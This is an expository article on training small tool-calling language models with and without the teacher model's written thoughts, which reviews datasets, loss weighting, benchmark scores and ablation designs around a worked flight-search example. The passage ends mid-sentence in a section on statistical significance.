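# Training tool-calling models with and without the teacher's thoughts: what the ablation experiments show

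## Thoughts in tool-use training data and how they are removed

A tool call is a structured request in which a language model names a function and gives values for its arguments. A program outside the model executes the request and returns the result as text. Tool calls let a chatbot do things it could not do by writing prose alone, such as looking up today's weather or booking a train seat.

Smaller models often learn tool calling from larger ones. A strong model, the teacher, works through thousands of tasks, and developers train a weaker model, the student, to reproduce what it wrote. In many of these records, a short passage of free text comes before each call and seems to explain why the teacher made that call with those values. This passage is called a thought, though papers also use the terms rationale, reasoning trace and chain of thought. Reading a thought isn't enough to tell whether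 the call depends on it. One direct test, called thought removal, is to train the same student twice, once on the full records and once on the same records with the thoughts deleted, and then compare the two students' calls.

### One trajectory, with and without its thoughts

A trajectory is the full record of one task: the request, then the thoughts, tool calls and results in order. Suppose that on Tuesday 3 March 2026 a user asks for the cheapest flight from Oslo to Rome on Friday. The teacher model needs two tries to complete the task with its only tool, search_flights, which takes an origin, a destination and a date and returns flights with their prices.

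The table lists each part of the trajectory, and the right-hand columns show its role in training, first with the thoughts and then without them. The student learns to write the targets and receives the context only as input.

| Part | Text | With thoughts | Thoughts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Today is Tuesday 3 March 2026. Find the cheapest flight from Oslo to Rome on Friday. | context | context |
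| First thought | Today is Tuesday 3 March, so Friday is 2026-03-06. | target | absent |
| First call | search_flights(origin="Oslo", destination="Rome", date="2026-03-06") | target | target |
| First result | Error: origin and destination must be airport codes. | context | context |
| Second thought | The tool accepts only airport codes. Oslo is OSL, and Rome's main airport is FCO. | target | absent |
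| Second call | search_flights(origin="OSL", destination="FCO", date="2026-03-06") | target | target |
| Second result | A list of flights with prices | context | context |

The teacher then answers the user with the lowest fare. Both versions contain the right date and, eventually, the right codes, but the version without thoughts omits the written reasoning that led from "Friday" to 2026-03-06 and from the error message to "OSL".

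### How a trajectory becomes training data

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to reproduce the tokens (words or pieces of words) of given examples. At each position the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually follows in the record. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *ToolACE*, a paper on generating tool-use dialogues, write the loss on one example like this, and use it to gauge how hard the example is for the student:

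loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the input and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the response. The sum covers only the response, so the student is not penalized for failing to predict the user's request. In longer trajectories, trainers normally mask the tool results too, leaving those tokens out of the sum. The tool will supply the results when the student is deployed, and a student trained to write them might make up flight prices instead of waiting for the tool to return them.

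Some developers train on a whole trajectory at once, and others cut it into steps. In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) cut 800 multi-turn dialogues into steps. After filtering, they had 1,470 examples, each with one call as its target and the earlier calls and results as context. They used these examples for reinforcement learning, but the same method works for fine-tuning. The flight trajectory would give two such examples. Unless someone filters out the first, the student learns from it to send "Oslo", which causes an error.

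Now write x for everything that stands before a step (the request, the tool descriptions, earlier results), r for the thought and y for the call. Dang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates*, set out the two training targets in nearly these symbols, with the tools as a separate term. With thoughts, the student learns

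p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

and without them it learns

p(y | x).

The first line is the chain rule of probability. Taking logarithms splits the loss into one sum for writing the thought and another for writing the call given the thought. In the flight example, the second sum is easy because the student can copy "2026-03-06" from a few tokens earlier. The hard part, working out the date from "Tuesday 3 March" and "Friday", happens in the thought. A student trained on bare calls has to do this without intermediate text, within the computation that produces the date tokens. At the second call, this difference remains for the airport codes but disappears for the date, which the failed first call already contains.

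After training, the first student writes a thought of its own before each call, and the second goes straight to the call. Their calls are still comparable. Summing over all the thoughts that the first student might write gives its overall probability for a call,

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r),

which is the quantity that the second student learned directly. The formula also shows how a thought can do damage: if the student writes the wrong date in r, faithful copying puts the wrong date in y. Deleting the thoughts has side effects as well, a shorter training text among them.

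### A thought that does work and a thought that does none

A gloss is a thought that describes or justifies a call already fixed without it. If the first thought in the table were "I will now search for flights," for example, it would be true and sound like reasoning, but the call is visibly a search for flights, and the thought has no bearing on the origin, destination or date. The original thought supplies a value that the request does not state. It has decision content if that value changes which call the model makes or the arguments it uses.

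The same thought can be decision content for one model and a gloss for another. Liu and colleagues reprint a sample from API-Bank, a test of tool use, in which a user asks for an alarm at "8 am tomorrow" and mentions that today is 2021-10-13. The correct output is a bare call with the time set to 2021-10-14 08:00:00, and the prompt does not allow any explanation. A model that gets this right does the date arithmetic without writing it down. If such a model is given the flight request, the sentence about Friday may add nothing. The second thought is also less clear-cut than it looks, since the error message already shows what is wrong, and a model that knows Oslo's code could go straight from the message to "OSL".

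### Datasets with thoughts and datasets with bare calls

The ToolBench dataset includes the teacher's thoughts. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, built it by having ChatGPT solve tasks with 16,464 real web APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. At every step ChatGPT had to write a thought, then the name of an API, then the parameters. The API then ran, and its response became context for the next step. ChatGPT could abandon a path that looked hopeless and branch off to try another. The team kept only the 126,486 paths that passed a final check and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on them. The flight trajectory has the same structure and would probably pass the same check, which depends on whether the final answer resolves the request, because one failed call does not prevent that.

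Zhang and colleagues say that synthetic tool-use datasets often lack explicit reasoning, so training covers only the calls. They took their own raw data from two such datasets, xLAM and ToolACE.

The xLAM dataset has 60,000 entries, each with three fields: the request, the available tools and the answers, which are lists of calls. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang et al., 2024) describes how a group at Salesforce produced it. The group usually asked the generating models for a "thought" field as well, because this raised the share of outputs that passed its automatic checks. The published format has no such field, and the prompt for training student models on the data requires them to output only the calls, in a fixed format. Each entry also covers a single turn, so it could not include the second half of the flight example, with its error and correction.

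ToolACE contains longer dialogues, in which language models play the user, the assistant and the tool. The assistant follows a structured thinking process before each decision, generates every action several times and keeps it only when the versions agree. The dialogues printed in the paper show none of that thinking. In one of them, a user asks for a count of live soccer events, some basketball statistics and the latest media about the Lakers. The assistant answers with three calls, which include a time zone of −4.0 and a team number of 13, though neither value appears in the request. The values may come from tool descriptions that the printed version abridges, but the example trains a student to produce them without showing the reasoning behind them.

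Thoughts helped to produce both datasets, but the developers removed them before any student was trained on the data. They did not train a second student with the thoughts left in, so there is no comparison to show how removing them affected performance.

Thoughts also differ in whether they were written before or after the call. In ToolBench the teacher wrote the thought first, so it could have influenced the call. Dang and colleagues gave a model the request, the tools and the correct call from ToolACE, and asked it for reasoning that leads to that call. In both cases the thought r comes before the call y in the training text, so the order of the tokens doesn't show which was written first.

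### What the tests count

A call can have the wrong function name or the wrong arguments. If a student answers the flight request by calling a hotel search, the name is wrong. If it calls search_flights with the date 2026-03-07, only an argument is wrong, and the user gets Saturday's fares. Some papers score names and arguments separately. *Hammer* (2024), which presents small tool-calling models for personal devices, has one score that counts a call as correct only if both are right. Call accuracy usually means either this kind of score or the share of calls that run and return the correct result.

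The standard test is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL; Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Its main method parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function name, argument names and values, and compares the tree with a reference answer. This checks the function, the required arguments, and their types and values without having to run the tool. *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of data formats for tool use, points out that a fixed matching rule avoids the cost and variance of using a language model as judge. A smaller set of tests does execute the call and compares the outcomes. Other tests, which BFCL calls irrelevance detection, offer only unsuitable tools, and the correct response is to make no call.

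Scores from different versions of BFCL are not comparable. According to the page for its software, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the second version added the "Live" part, which uses requests contributed by real users, the third added multi-turn tasks, and the fourth added web search and memory. Salesforce's 7-billion-parameter xLAM model has an overall score of 79.41 in the table that *Hammer* reprints and 51.45 in the one that the ToolACE paper reprints, though both tables are from 20 September 2024. The second table includes multi-turn tasks, on which the model scored zero, and it averages the parts differently. The parts also differ in difficulty. The 8-billion-parameter student trained on ToolACE scored 89.27 on the expert-written single-turn requests, 73.21 on the Live ones and 14.37 on multi-turn tasks.

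Task success is whether a model completed the whole job, regardless of which calls it made. For ToolBench, Qin and colleagues measure it with a pass rate, the share of requests that a model completes within a limited budget. ChatGPT judges each solution path at least four times, and the majority verdict counts. These verdicts matched those of human annotators 87.1% of the time. A model also passes if it tries every available tool, gets nothing useful and gives up, so a pass does not always mean that the user got an answer.

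Recovery is the share of failed calls after which the model goes on to make a call that works. In the flight example, the model recovers by sending "OSL" after the error. Qin and colleagues call the opposite a "faulty loop", in which a model keeps calling an API in the same wrong way. Tests of single calls can't measure recovery, because a student that sends "Oslo" gets a zero whether or not it would have corrected itself on the next try.

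Comparing scores across these datasets doesn't isolate the effect of thoughts, because the datasets also differ in their tools, requests and quality checks. The ToolACE team (Liu and colleagues) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 examples from each of the three datasets and tested it on BFCL. The overall scores were 58.19 for ToolACE, 40.51 for xLAM and 24.90 for ToolBench, the dataset known for its thoughts. The team attributed ToolBench's low score to its concentration on multi-step tasks. Much of the gap comes from irrelevance detection, because a student that has hardly ever seen an example of declining to call a tool will call one anyway, with or without thoughts in its training data. On that measure, the ToolBench student scored 4.41 and the ToolACE student 86.42.

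## Three views of what the thoughts do

Researchers disagree about why a student trained with thoughts might make better calls than one trained without them. On the content view, the student works out the call in the thought and would often get it wrong otherwise. On the gloss view, the thought describes or defends a call that the student would have made anyway. On the training-aid view, the student learns more from examples that include thoughts, but afterwards it can make its calls without writing any. The researchers below don't use these names, and some hold parts of more than one view.

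### Thoughts as decision content

Models sometimes pick an unsuitable function, fill in a wrong value or misread what the user wants. Dang and colleagues blame these mistakes on a poor grasp of the user's goal and the tool's documentation, so they have the model think through both before it writes the call. The thoughts follow a seven-step template in which the model identifies candidate functions, decides whether they are relevant, reads their documentation, extracts the parameters from the request, converts types or implicit values where necessary, drafts the call and checks it.

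In the flight example, the conversion step turns "Friday" into 2026-03-06. Reading the documentation could prevent the first error if the documentation mentions airport codes. Dang and colleagues consider free-form thinking insufficient for structured calls and sometimes harmful, so they attribute a thought's value to the particular sub-tasks the model completes in it.

*AGENTBANK* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which presents a collection of more than 50,000 trajectories from 16 kinds of task, argues that training on thoughts helps students generalize. A thought spells out the planning behind an action, so a student can learn from both. Without thoughts, the paper argues, students tend to mimic the style of the training tasks and overfit, fitting those tasks so closely that they do poorly on others. The flight trajectory shows why this might happen. A student trained on the corrected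 call alone learns that Oslo is OSL. If it also sees the thought "The tool accepts only airport codes", it could learn to look for the cause of an error in the error message, which would also help with a hotel or train tool.

Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, train web agents, models that operate websites through clicks and keystrokes, which serve as their tool calls. They argue for keeping the teacher's thoughts intact, because a student trained on thoughts that break off in the middle learns to write thoughts that break off too. They suggest that this may be worse than learning to act without explicit reasoning. On the content view, this is because a thought that breaks off can omit what the call needs. In "Today is Tuesday 3 March, so Friday is 2026-03-06", the call needs only the date at the end.

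### Thoughts as glosses

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reasoning models, which write out a long thought before they answer or act, decide before or after they write that thought. The paper gives two arguments that the decision comes first. If a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, can predict the decision before the model has written any of its thought, the decision probably does not originate in the text. And if researchers push those activations towards the opposite decision, and the model then writes a thought in favour of the new one, the thought looks like a justification after the fact. The paper builds on Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that models can rely on a hidden cue and give an explanation that leaves it out.

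Esakkiraja and colleagues study only the decision of whether to call a tool. A model could be certain to search for flights before it has worked out which date to search for, so their claim allows that the thoughts may still help decide a call's arguments. They do not go as far as a stronger gloss view, which would hold that the function and every value are fixed in advance.

Zhang and colleagues instead criticize how students acquire their thoughts. They say, crediting Chen and colleagues (2025), that a student trained to reproduce a teacher's thoughts often ends up with "pseudo reasoning", meaning that it picks up surface patterns without internalizing how to make the decision. This is plausible because supervised fine-tuning gives every token of a thought the same weight in the loss, and much of a thought is stock phrasing. A student can lower its loss by learning the pattern "Today is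 ..., so ... is ..." well before it can fill in the right date. When a user then asks for a flight next Thursday, the student writes a fluent sentence with the wrong date and copies that date into the call.

Zhang and colleagues still train models to write a thought. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out its own responses and receives a reward for good ones. Their reward is 1 if the response has a thought and a call in the required places and the call matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on the thought's content, so the model can develop whatever reasoning leads to correct calls. They hope that reasoning learned this way will carry over to unfamiliar tasks, so their position is close to the content view except on copied thoughts.

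### Thoughts as an aid to training

The main proponents of this view study distillation, the training of small models on the output of large ones, in question answering and similar language tasks, where an answer takes the place of the call y. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a room 11 feet by 15 feet whose owner already has 16 square feet of carpet and wants to know how much more to buy. A student can learn little about the method from the bare answer. The thought includes the rule that area is length times width, which a small model might otherwise need many examples to learn.

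Their student does not write the thought before the answer. It learns two separate tasks from the same question, and a prefix on the input tells it whether to produce the answer or the thought. In the notation of the previous section, the loss on one example is

loss = −log p(y | x) − λ log p(r | x),

where λ sets how much weight the thought receives. In ordinary training with thoughts, the term for the call is −log p(y | x, r), so the student can copy a value from the thought. Here r is missing from the condition on y. Learning to write the thought can improve the answer only by changing the model's weights, which both tasks share, and once training is over the student can answer directly.

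Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, separate the two by changing the order. Their students learn to write the answer first and the thought after it:

p(y, r | x) = p(y | x) · p(r | x, y).

Wadhwa and colleagues put the thought after the answer in the training data, so the student's answer can't depend on it. From tests on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, they conclude that small models can benefit from thoughts in training without writing out any reasoning once trained. They attribute the benefit to a richer training signal, but acknowledge that they have not fully explained the mechanism. In their account, a few key words that connect the question to the answer are enough to supply that signal, even in scrambled order, as long as the words come after the answer. Xiaoshu Chen and colleagues (2024) also put the thought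 last, to reduce its influence on the answer.

Thoughts might also help in simpler ways. Dang and colleagues designed their examples partly to teach correct formatting, and a student trained on a fixed layout may produce fewer calls that a program cannot read. A thought placed before the call also gives the model more tokens to compute with, regardless of its content. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced thoughts with meaningless filler tokens and concluded that extra computation could not explain the whole benefit. Lù and Reddy suggest that short thoughts may be easier for a student to learn from, since they contain less irrelevant deliberation.

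It is uncertain how far this extends to tool calls. A multiple-choice answer is one option from a short list, whereas a tool call can contain several values that the student has to work out and write exactly. Without a written thought, a student might choose the right option but still get the values in a call wrong.

### Teacher, text and student

Some of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the thought caused the teacher's call, whether the thought's text contains information about the call, and whether the student's own thought affects the student's call. Evidence on one question may not answer the others.

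**The teacher.** To find out whether a thought caused the teacher's call, researchers would have to change the thought before the teacher writes the call and see whether the call changes. Some datasets don't need this test, because the thoughts in the training data were written after the calls and so can't have caused them. For many of their tasks, Song and colleagues first collected correct actions and then asked a GPT model to write a thought for each one. Dang and colleagues also had thoughts written for known calls. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026), a paper on visual agents for spatial reasoning, describes trajectories that GPT-5 produced and a second model edited. The second model rewrote the thoughts to make the reasoning more varied, but left the calls, results and answers unchanged.

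**The text.** A thought contains information about the call if it makes the call easier to predict for someone who already has the context. For a given thought and call, the quantity

log [ p(y | x, r) / p(y | x) ]

measures how much. It is zero if the thought adds nothing and negative if the thought misleads. Its size depends on which model supplies the probabilities.

In a related check, Dang and colleagues give a model the request, the tools and the thought, and keep the thought only if the model then produces an acceptable call. This filters out misleading thoughts, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones add anything, because the model might have produced the same call from the request and tools alone. A thought can also contain information that is of little use to a student. For example, a teacher that has seen the correct call could write "I should search for flights on 2026-03-06",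 which states the date without any of the steps for working it out. A student trained on that sentence has to produce the date without those steps, just as it would in a call with no thought.

Researchers can edit the student's own thought to test whether it affects the tool call. If they change 2026-03-06 to 2026-03-07 in the thought and the student then searches for flights on 2026-03-07, the call depends on the thought.

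The same thought can be a gloss for the teacher and decision content for the student, or the reverse. A weak student may need to write out a date calculation that its teacher did silently. Conversely, a teacher may need its thought, while a student that has seen thousands of similar requests learns to go straight from the request to the call and writes a thought that doesn't change the call. The visible text also may not be the reasoning that the teacher used. Lù and Reddy suspect that a teacher with a large thinking budget deliberates more internally and leaves only a summary for the student to learn from.

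Thought removal bears on the student, but it combines two effects. Let A be the student trained with thoughts and B the student trained without them. Then

score(A with thoughts) − score(B) = [score(A with thoughts) − score(A without thoughts)] + [score(A without thoughts) − score(B)],

where "with" and "without" refer to whether A writes thoughts when it is tested. The first bracket is what A gains by writing them. The second is what A gains from having learned from them, even when it writes none. A plain thought-removal experiment measures only the total on the left. The content view predicts a large first bracket and the training-aid view a large second one, while on the gloss view both should be close to zero.

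To separate the effect of training on thoughts from the effect of writing them at test time, researchers also have to test the thought-trained student without its thoughts. This test can be unfair, since a student that has always written a thought first may do worse without one simply because the format is unfamiliar. Hsieh and colleagues avoid the problem by training their student to answer directly from the start.

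### What each view predicts

The table lists each view's predictions, assuming that view alone is correct. "Gain" means an improvement over a student trained on the same trajectories without thoughts. More than one view could be partly correct, since one trajectory can contain both a date calculation and "I will now search for flights."

Easy calls are a weak test because all three views are compatible with a small gain or none. Experiments with thoughts written for known calls can provide evidence against the gloss view but do little to separate the other two. The most direct way to separate those two is to train a student with thoughts and run it without them.

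| Case | Decision content | Gloss | Training aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy single calls | Little gain, because the request already states the values | No gain | Some gain, mainly when training examples are scarce |
| Unseen tasks | Large gain, because the planning carries over to new tools | No gain, or a loss if the student copies familiar phrases | Gain where the thoughts taught something that the new tasks require |
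| Argument values | Gain on values that need working out, little on values copied from the request | No gain, or a loss if copied phrasing brings in wrong values | Gain on function names, values and format alike |
| Failed calls | More recoveries, because the student works out the cause of the error in its thought | No more recoveries, only new justifications for the same call | More recoveries, even when the student writes no thought |
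| Thoughts cut short | Most of the gain disappears, and the student may do worse than with no thoughts | Little change | Part of the gain remains |
| Thoughts written for known calls | As useful as original thoughts if they include the steps that lead to the values | No gain | Useful, whichever came first |
| Trained with thoughts, run without them | The gain disappears | The calls stay the same | The gain remains |

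## What else changes when the thoughts are removed

Suppose a student trained with thoughts gets 80% of its calls right, and a student trained without them gets 75%. The five-point gap might reflect information that the thoughts contained, but deleting them also gives the student less text to compute with, changes what the training loss measures, and removes notes that later steps could have used. It can also conflict with how the base model (the model before this training) tends to respond. Some of these changes lower the second student's score and others may raise it, so even equal scores wouldn't prove that the thoughts contained no useful information.

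### Less text to compute with

A student that generates 200 tokens of thought runs 200 extra forward passes before it outputs a function name, so a student trained on calls without thoughts may do worse simply because it does less computation first.

Replacing the thoughts with meaningless filler can test for this, as Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*. They trained LLaMA-2-7B twice on each of 18 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to sentiment classification, once with thoughts written by GPT-3.5 and once with the answers alone. Thoughts raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four maths datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. Using filler instead removed this loss, returning accuracy to the level of the answer-only student. The filler had the same length and position as the thoughts, so the loss came from what the thoughts meant.

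Zhu and colleagues also read 100 cases in which only the student trained on thoughts was wrong. The thought was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18 and only repeated the question in 23. These tasks are not tool calls, but the thoughts that repeat the question look much like the gloss "I will now search for flights."

### The loss moves onto the call

Ordinary fine-tuning averages the loss over all the tokens that the student has to write. With 200 thought tokens and 30 call tokens, that gives

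loss = (200/230) · L_thought + (30/230) · L_call ≈ 0.87 · L_thought + 0.13 · L_call,

where L_thought and L_call are the average losses per token in each part. Without the thoughts, the loss is simply L_call. The weight on the call has risen from 13% to 100%, nearly eightfold.

The calls' share of the loss can be even smaller than their share of the tokens, because call tokens are easy to predict once the thought has supplied the values. If the average loss is 0.6 on a thought token and 0.1 on a call token, the calls account for only about 2% of the total loss. A wrong digit in a date barely changes the average loss, but it makes the call wrong.

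This side effect favours the student trained without thoughts, because all of its training goes into the calls. The comparison may therefore understate the value of the thoughts. Deleting the thoughts can also have the opposite effect, because that student has 30 target tokens to learn from, compared with 230 for the other. If the trainer packs short examples together, it also receives fewer updates in the same number of passes through the data.

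Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BalanceSFT*, tried to correct the imbalance without giving up the thoughts. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had circulated an earlier version of the method as *FunReason*. In their data, which pairs xLAM requests with thoughts written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B, thoughts average 351 tokens and calls 31, so the calls get about 8% of the weight. *BalanceSFT* replaces the token shares with an adjustable one:

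loss = α · L_thought + (1 − α) · L_call.

The value of α is learned during training. From starting points between 0.5 and 0.9, it ended between 0.68 and 0.72, which gives the calls about 30% of the weight. Something other than the formula must keep α near 0.7, because for any given pair of losses the formula's value is lowest at α = 0 or α = 1.

The method's other component has the model retry examples with faulty calls and adds the new solutions that a panel of judge models accepts. Hao and colleagues tested the two components separately on BFCL. All the students in the table learned from thoughts, and the scores are percentages.

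| Base model | Reweighted loss | Added hard examples | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | no | no | 81.73 | 38.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | yes | no | 82.20 | 41.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | no | yes | 83.85 | 43.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | yes | yes | 84.00 | 47.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no | no | 73.67 | 33.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | yes | no | 76.82 | 34.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no | yes | 78.28 | 35.75 |
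| Llama-3.2-3B | yes | yes | 78.99 | 36.12 |

Reweighting alone helped both models, though the hard examples helped more. A student trained with thoughts in the ordinary way is therefore probably weaker than it could be, which makes it too weak a benchmark for a removal experiment.

The *FunReason* experiments also varied α by hand. Accuracy on BFCL's Live requests rose as α increased from 0.1, then fell. The share that thoughts get in ordinary training, more than 0.9, was past the peak. Students trained at low α did poorly, but they had little training in writing thoughts and still had to write them when tested, so their results do not show that thoughts are necessary. Neither version of the work includes a student trained on bare calls.

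Plain fine-tuning on thoughts also hurt performance outside tool use. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 87% to 47%, but only to 84% with the full *BalanceSFT* method. Hao and colleagues think the reweighted loss prevents overfitting to long thoughts.

Earlier work seems to recommend the reverse. In *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give more weight to reasoning tokens, a method they call reasoning-highlighted fine-tuning. To identify these tokens, they train a copy of the model on 1% of the data, with the requests paired with the wrong responses. The copy can still learn phrases that fit any request, such as "I should call", but not details that depend on the request. Tokens that the copy predicts better than the original model does count as boilerplate, and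 the rest count as reasoning, whether they appear in a thought or a call. During training, the group with the larger loss gets more weight, and that is usually the reasoning tokens.

They trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama models on ToolBench, the xLAM data and general conversations. For LLaMA3-8B, the method raised accuracy on BFCL from 85.9% to 87.6%, and the pass rate on StableToolBench, a more stable version of the ToolBench test, from 43.1% to 50.1%. Accuracy on Nexus, a test of nested calls outside the training tasks, nearly doubled, from 14.0% to 27.8%. For LLaMA3.1-8B, accuracy on BFCL barely changed (89.3% to 89.4%), while accuracy on Nexus rose from 19.5% to 32.0%.

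In one example from Ye and colleagues, a function name counts partly as reasoning in the thought but entirely as boilerplate in the call, where the student can copy it. The date in the flight example would probably be classified the same way. Ye and colleagues would give a copied date little weight, while Hao and colleagues would give it more, so the two methods partly conflict. Both improve on equal weighting, which suggests that it is a poor default, but the results don't settle which weighting is best.

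### A clash with the base model's habits

Many recent base models already write a thought before each answer, inside a marked think block. Training such a model on calls without thoughts can teach it to stop writing them, and small formatting choices affect how often it stops. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, trained four of these models on chemistry answers without thoughts. Llama-R1-8B stopped writing usable thoughts on chemistry questions altogether when the training examples had no think block, but still wrote them 71% of the time when each example included an empty one. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing usable thoughts in both formats, even as their accuracy in chemistry rose to between 50% and 57%.

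Training with empty thought blocks also weakened the habit of writing thoughts in subjects outside the training data. After this training, Qwen3-8B wrote a usable thought for only 60% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It answered 80% of the questions correctly overall and 98% of those where it wrote a usable thought, which implies about 53% on the rest. Unless the model skipped its thoughts mainly on the harder questions, much of its drop in accuracy came from not using an ability it still had. Researchers who started a thought-removal experiment from this model could mistake that drop for evidence about the teacher's thoughts.

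Leaving the empty block out of the loss preserved more of the habit of thinking in most cases. Training on new thoughts written by GPT-5-mini kept nearly all of Llama-R1-8B's thoughts usable, but it left Olmo-3-7B with usable thoughts on only 22% of the maths questions, mostly because the others broke off. Twist and colleagues did not test tool calls, but the same problem can arise for web agents whose base model already reasons.

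If the base model doesn't normally write thoughts, a student trained to write them may score poorly because of how its output is checked. *From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026) describes a model that learned to write a think block before each call. Strict format checkers rejected many of its outputs because the block came before the marker that opens the call. A checker that expected the block found the right function name in 99.2% of 240 test cases. Anyone who used the strict checker to compare students trained with and without thoughts would have concluded that thoughts do serious harm.

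### Lost notes from earlier steps

In a longer trajectory, thoughts also serve as notes. Suppose the user wants a hotel in Rome as well as the flight, and the first thought includes "The user returns on Sunday, 2026-03-08." Two steps later, the student can copy that date into the hotel search. With thoughts, it chooses its third call according to

p(y₃ | x₁, r₁, y₁, o₁, r₂, y₂, o₂, r₃),

where x₁ is the original request and o₁ and o₂ are the tool results. Removing the thoughts deletes r₁ and r₂ as well as r₃. The student might fail at the hotel search because it has lost the old note, even if a new thought at that step would have added nothing.

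Earlier thoughts and the current thought can both contain information, but they serve different purposes. An experimenter can separate their effects by deleting only the earlier thoughts or only the current one. When the earlier thoughts are deleted, some of the information in them remains, because each earlier call still shows the values it used. Some chat formats already drop old thoughts from the context, which matters most when a model has to recover from an error.

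### Training with thoughts and running without them

Simply removing the thoughts changes both how the model is trained and how it runs. *The Reasoning Trap (2025)* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools, once with a thinking step and once without, keeping the data, reward and settings the same. Tool hallucination, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, rose moderately without the thinking step and sharply with it. This links the extra hallucination to the thinking step, but even with the matched setup, it doesn't show whether the model learned the tendency in training or hallucinates more only while writing thoughts.

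A crossed design separates the two by testing both students in both ways.

| | Run with thoughts | Run without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with thoughts | The combined effect of learning from thoughts and writing them | What the student retains from the thoughts when it cannot write any |
| Trained without thoughts | What the student gains from its own, untaught thoughts | The baseline |

The difference across the top row is the part of the gain described earlier that comes from writing thoughts, and the difference down the right-hand column is the part that comes from having learned from them. The left-hand column compares the teacher's style of thought with whatever the student would write without examples of thoughts in its training data.

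None of the four cells separates the meaning of the thoughts from the extra computation they provide, or removes the loss-share problem, so two further conditions are useful. The first replaces the thoughts with filler text, which keeps the extra computation but removes the meaning. The second keeps the thoughts in the training text but doesn't score the student on them, to remove the loss-share problem. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) sets up this second comparison for tool use, with one group of students scored on everything they write and another scored only on the calls and final answers.

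Removing the thoughts only when the model runs is easier to test, because it requires no training. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that taking away a grid-puzzle agent's private scratchpad tool lowered its success rate within two attempts from 57.50% to 51.75% and cut its cost by 32%. The paper notes that the drop in success rate could come from losing the extra tokens, the separate scratchpad or both.

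A short literature search found no study that trains a tool-calling student with thoughts and then tests it without them, though one may exist. The nearest full experiment is on robots. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) trained models that take a camera image and an instruction and produce arm movements. The models' thoughts listed subtasks, object positions and the next motion. The table gives success rates on 90 simulated tasks, averaged over three levels of difficulty, and on a real robot arm.

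| Training | Running | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements only | no thoughts | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Thoughts, then movements | thoughts | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| The same, with thoughts left out of some examples | no thoughts | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| First thoughts alone, then movements alone | no thoughts | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Thoughts and movements as separate tasks, mixed together | no thoughts | 69.3% | not tested |
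| Thoughts shown in some examples but not scored | no thoughts | 70.3% | not tested |
| Filler tokens | filler tokens | 63.4–63.9% | not tested |

Some training examples left out the thoughts, so the robot had learned to act without them and the test in the third row is fair. In simulation, the robot kept almost all the benefit of its training when it stopped writing thoughts, as the training-aid view predicts, but on the real arm it lost 17 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks were so narrow that the robot could memorize the thoughts. In the more varied real scenes, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle when it didn't write thoughts.

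The other rows help explain the gain. Filler lowered success, so extra computation was not the cause. Showing the model thoughts without training it to write them raised success by 2.9 points, compared with 9.0 when it also had to learn to write them. Mixing thoughts and movements as separate training tasks, much as Hsieh and colleagues did for question answering, raised it by only 1.9.

The kind of thought also matters. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports that descriptions of the movement itself were more useful for control than high-level descriptions of the task. It also reports that detailed but noisy scene descriptions could do harm if the robot always trained with them. None of these robots made tool calls, and unlike a date or an airport code, a movement doesn't have to match a reference exactly.

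Some studies of question answering and classification use other methods to train models on thoughts that the models need not write in use. Wadhwa and colleagues trained students to give the answer before the thought, and these students also did better than students that wrote the thought first. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) trains a classifier on thoughts that it can likewise leave out in use. *SCOTT* (2023) argues against both putting the thought after the answer and training it as a separate task, because a thought that cannot affect the answer may not explain it faithfully. This is a reason to put the thought first even if doing so lowers accuracy.

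Experiments on general reasoning models suggest something similar. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that models prompted to skip their long thoughts did as well as or better than the same models with thinking when they had enough attempts and only one had to succeed. This result is less useful for tool-calling agents that get only one attempt at a task, such as booking a flight.

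### How large a difference has to be

Chance alone produces gaps between students. If a model gets a share p of n test items right, the standard error of its score, the typical size of the chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For two models tested separately, the standard error of the difference is

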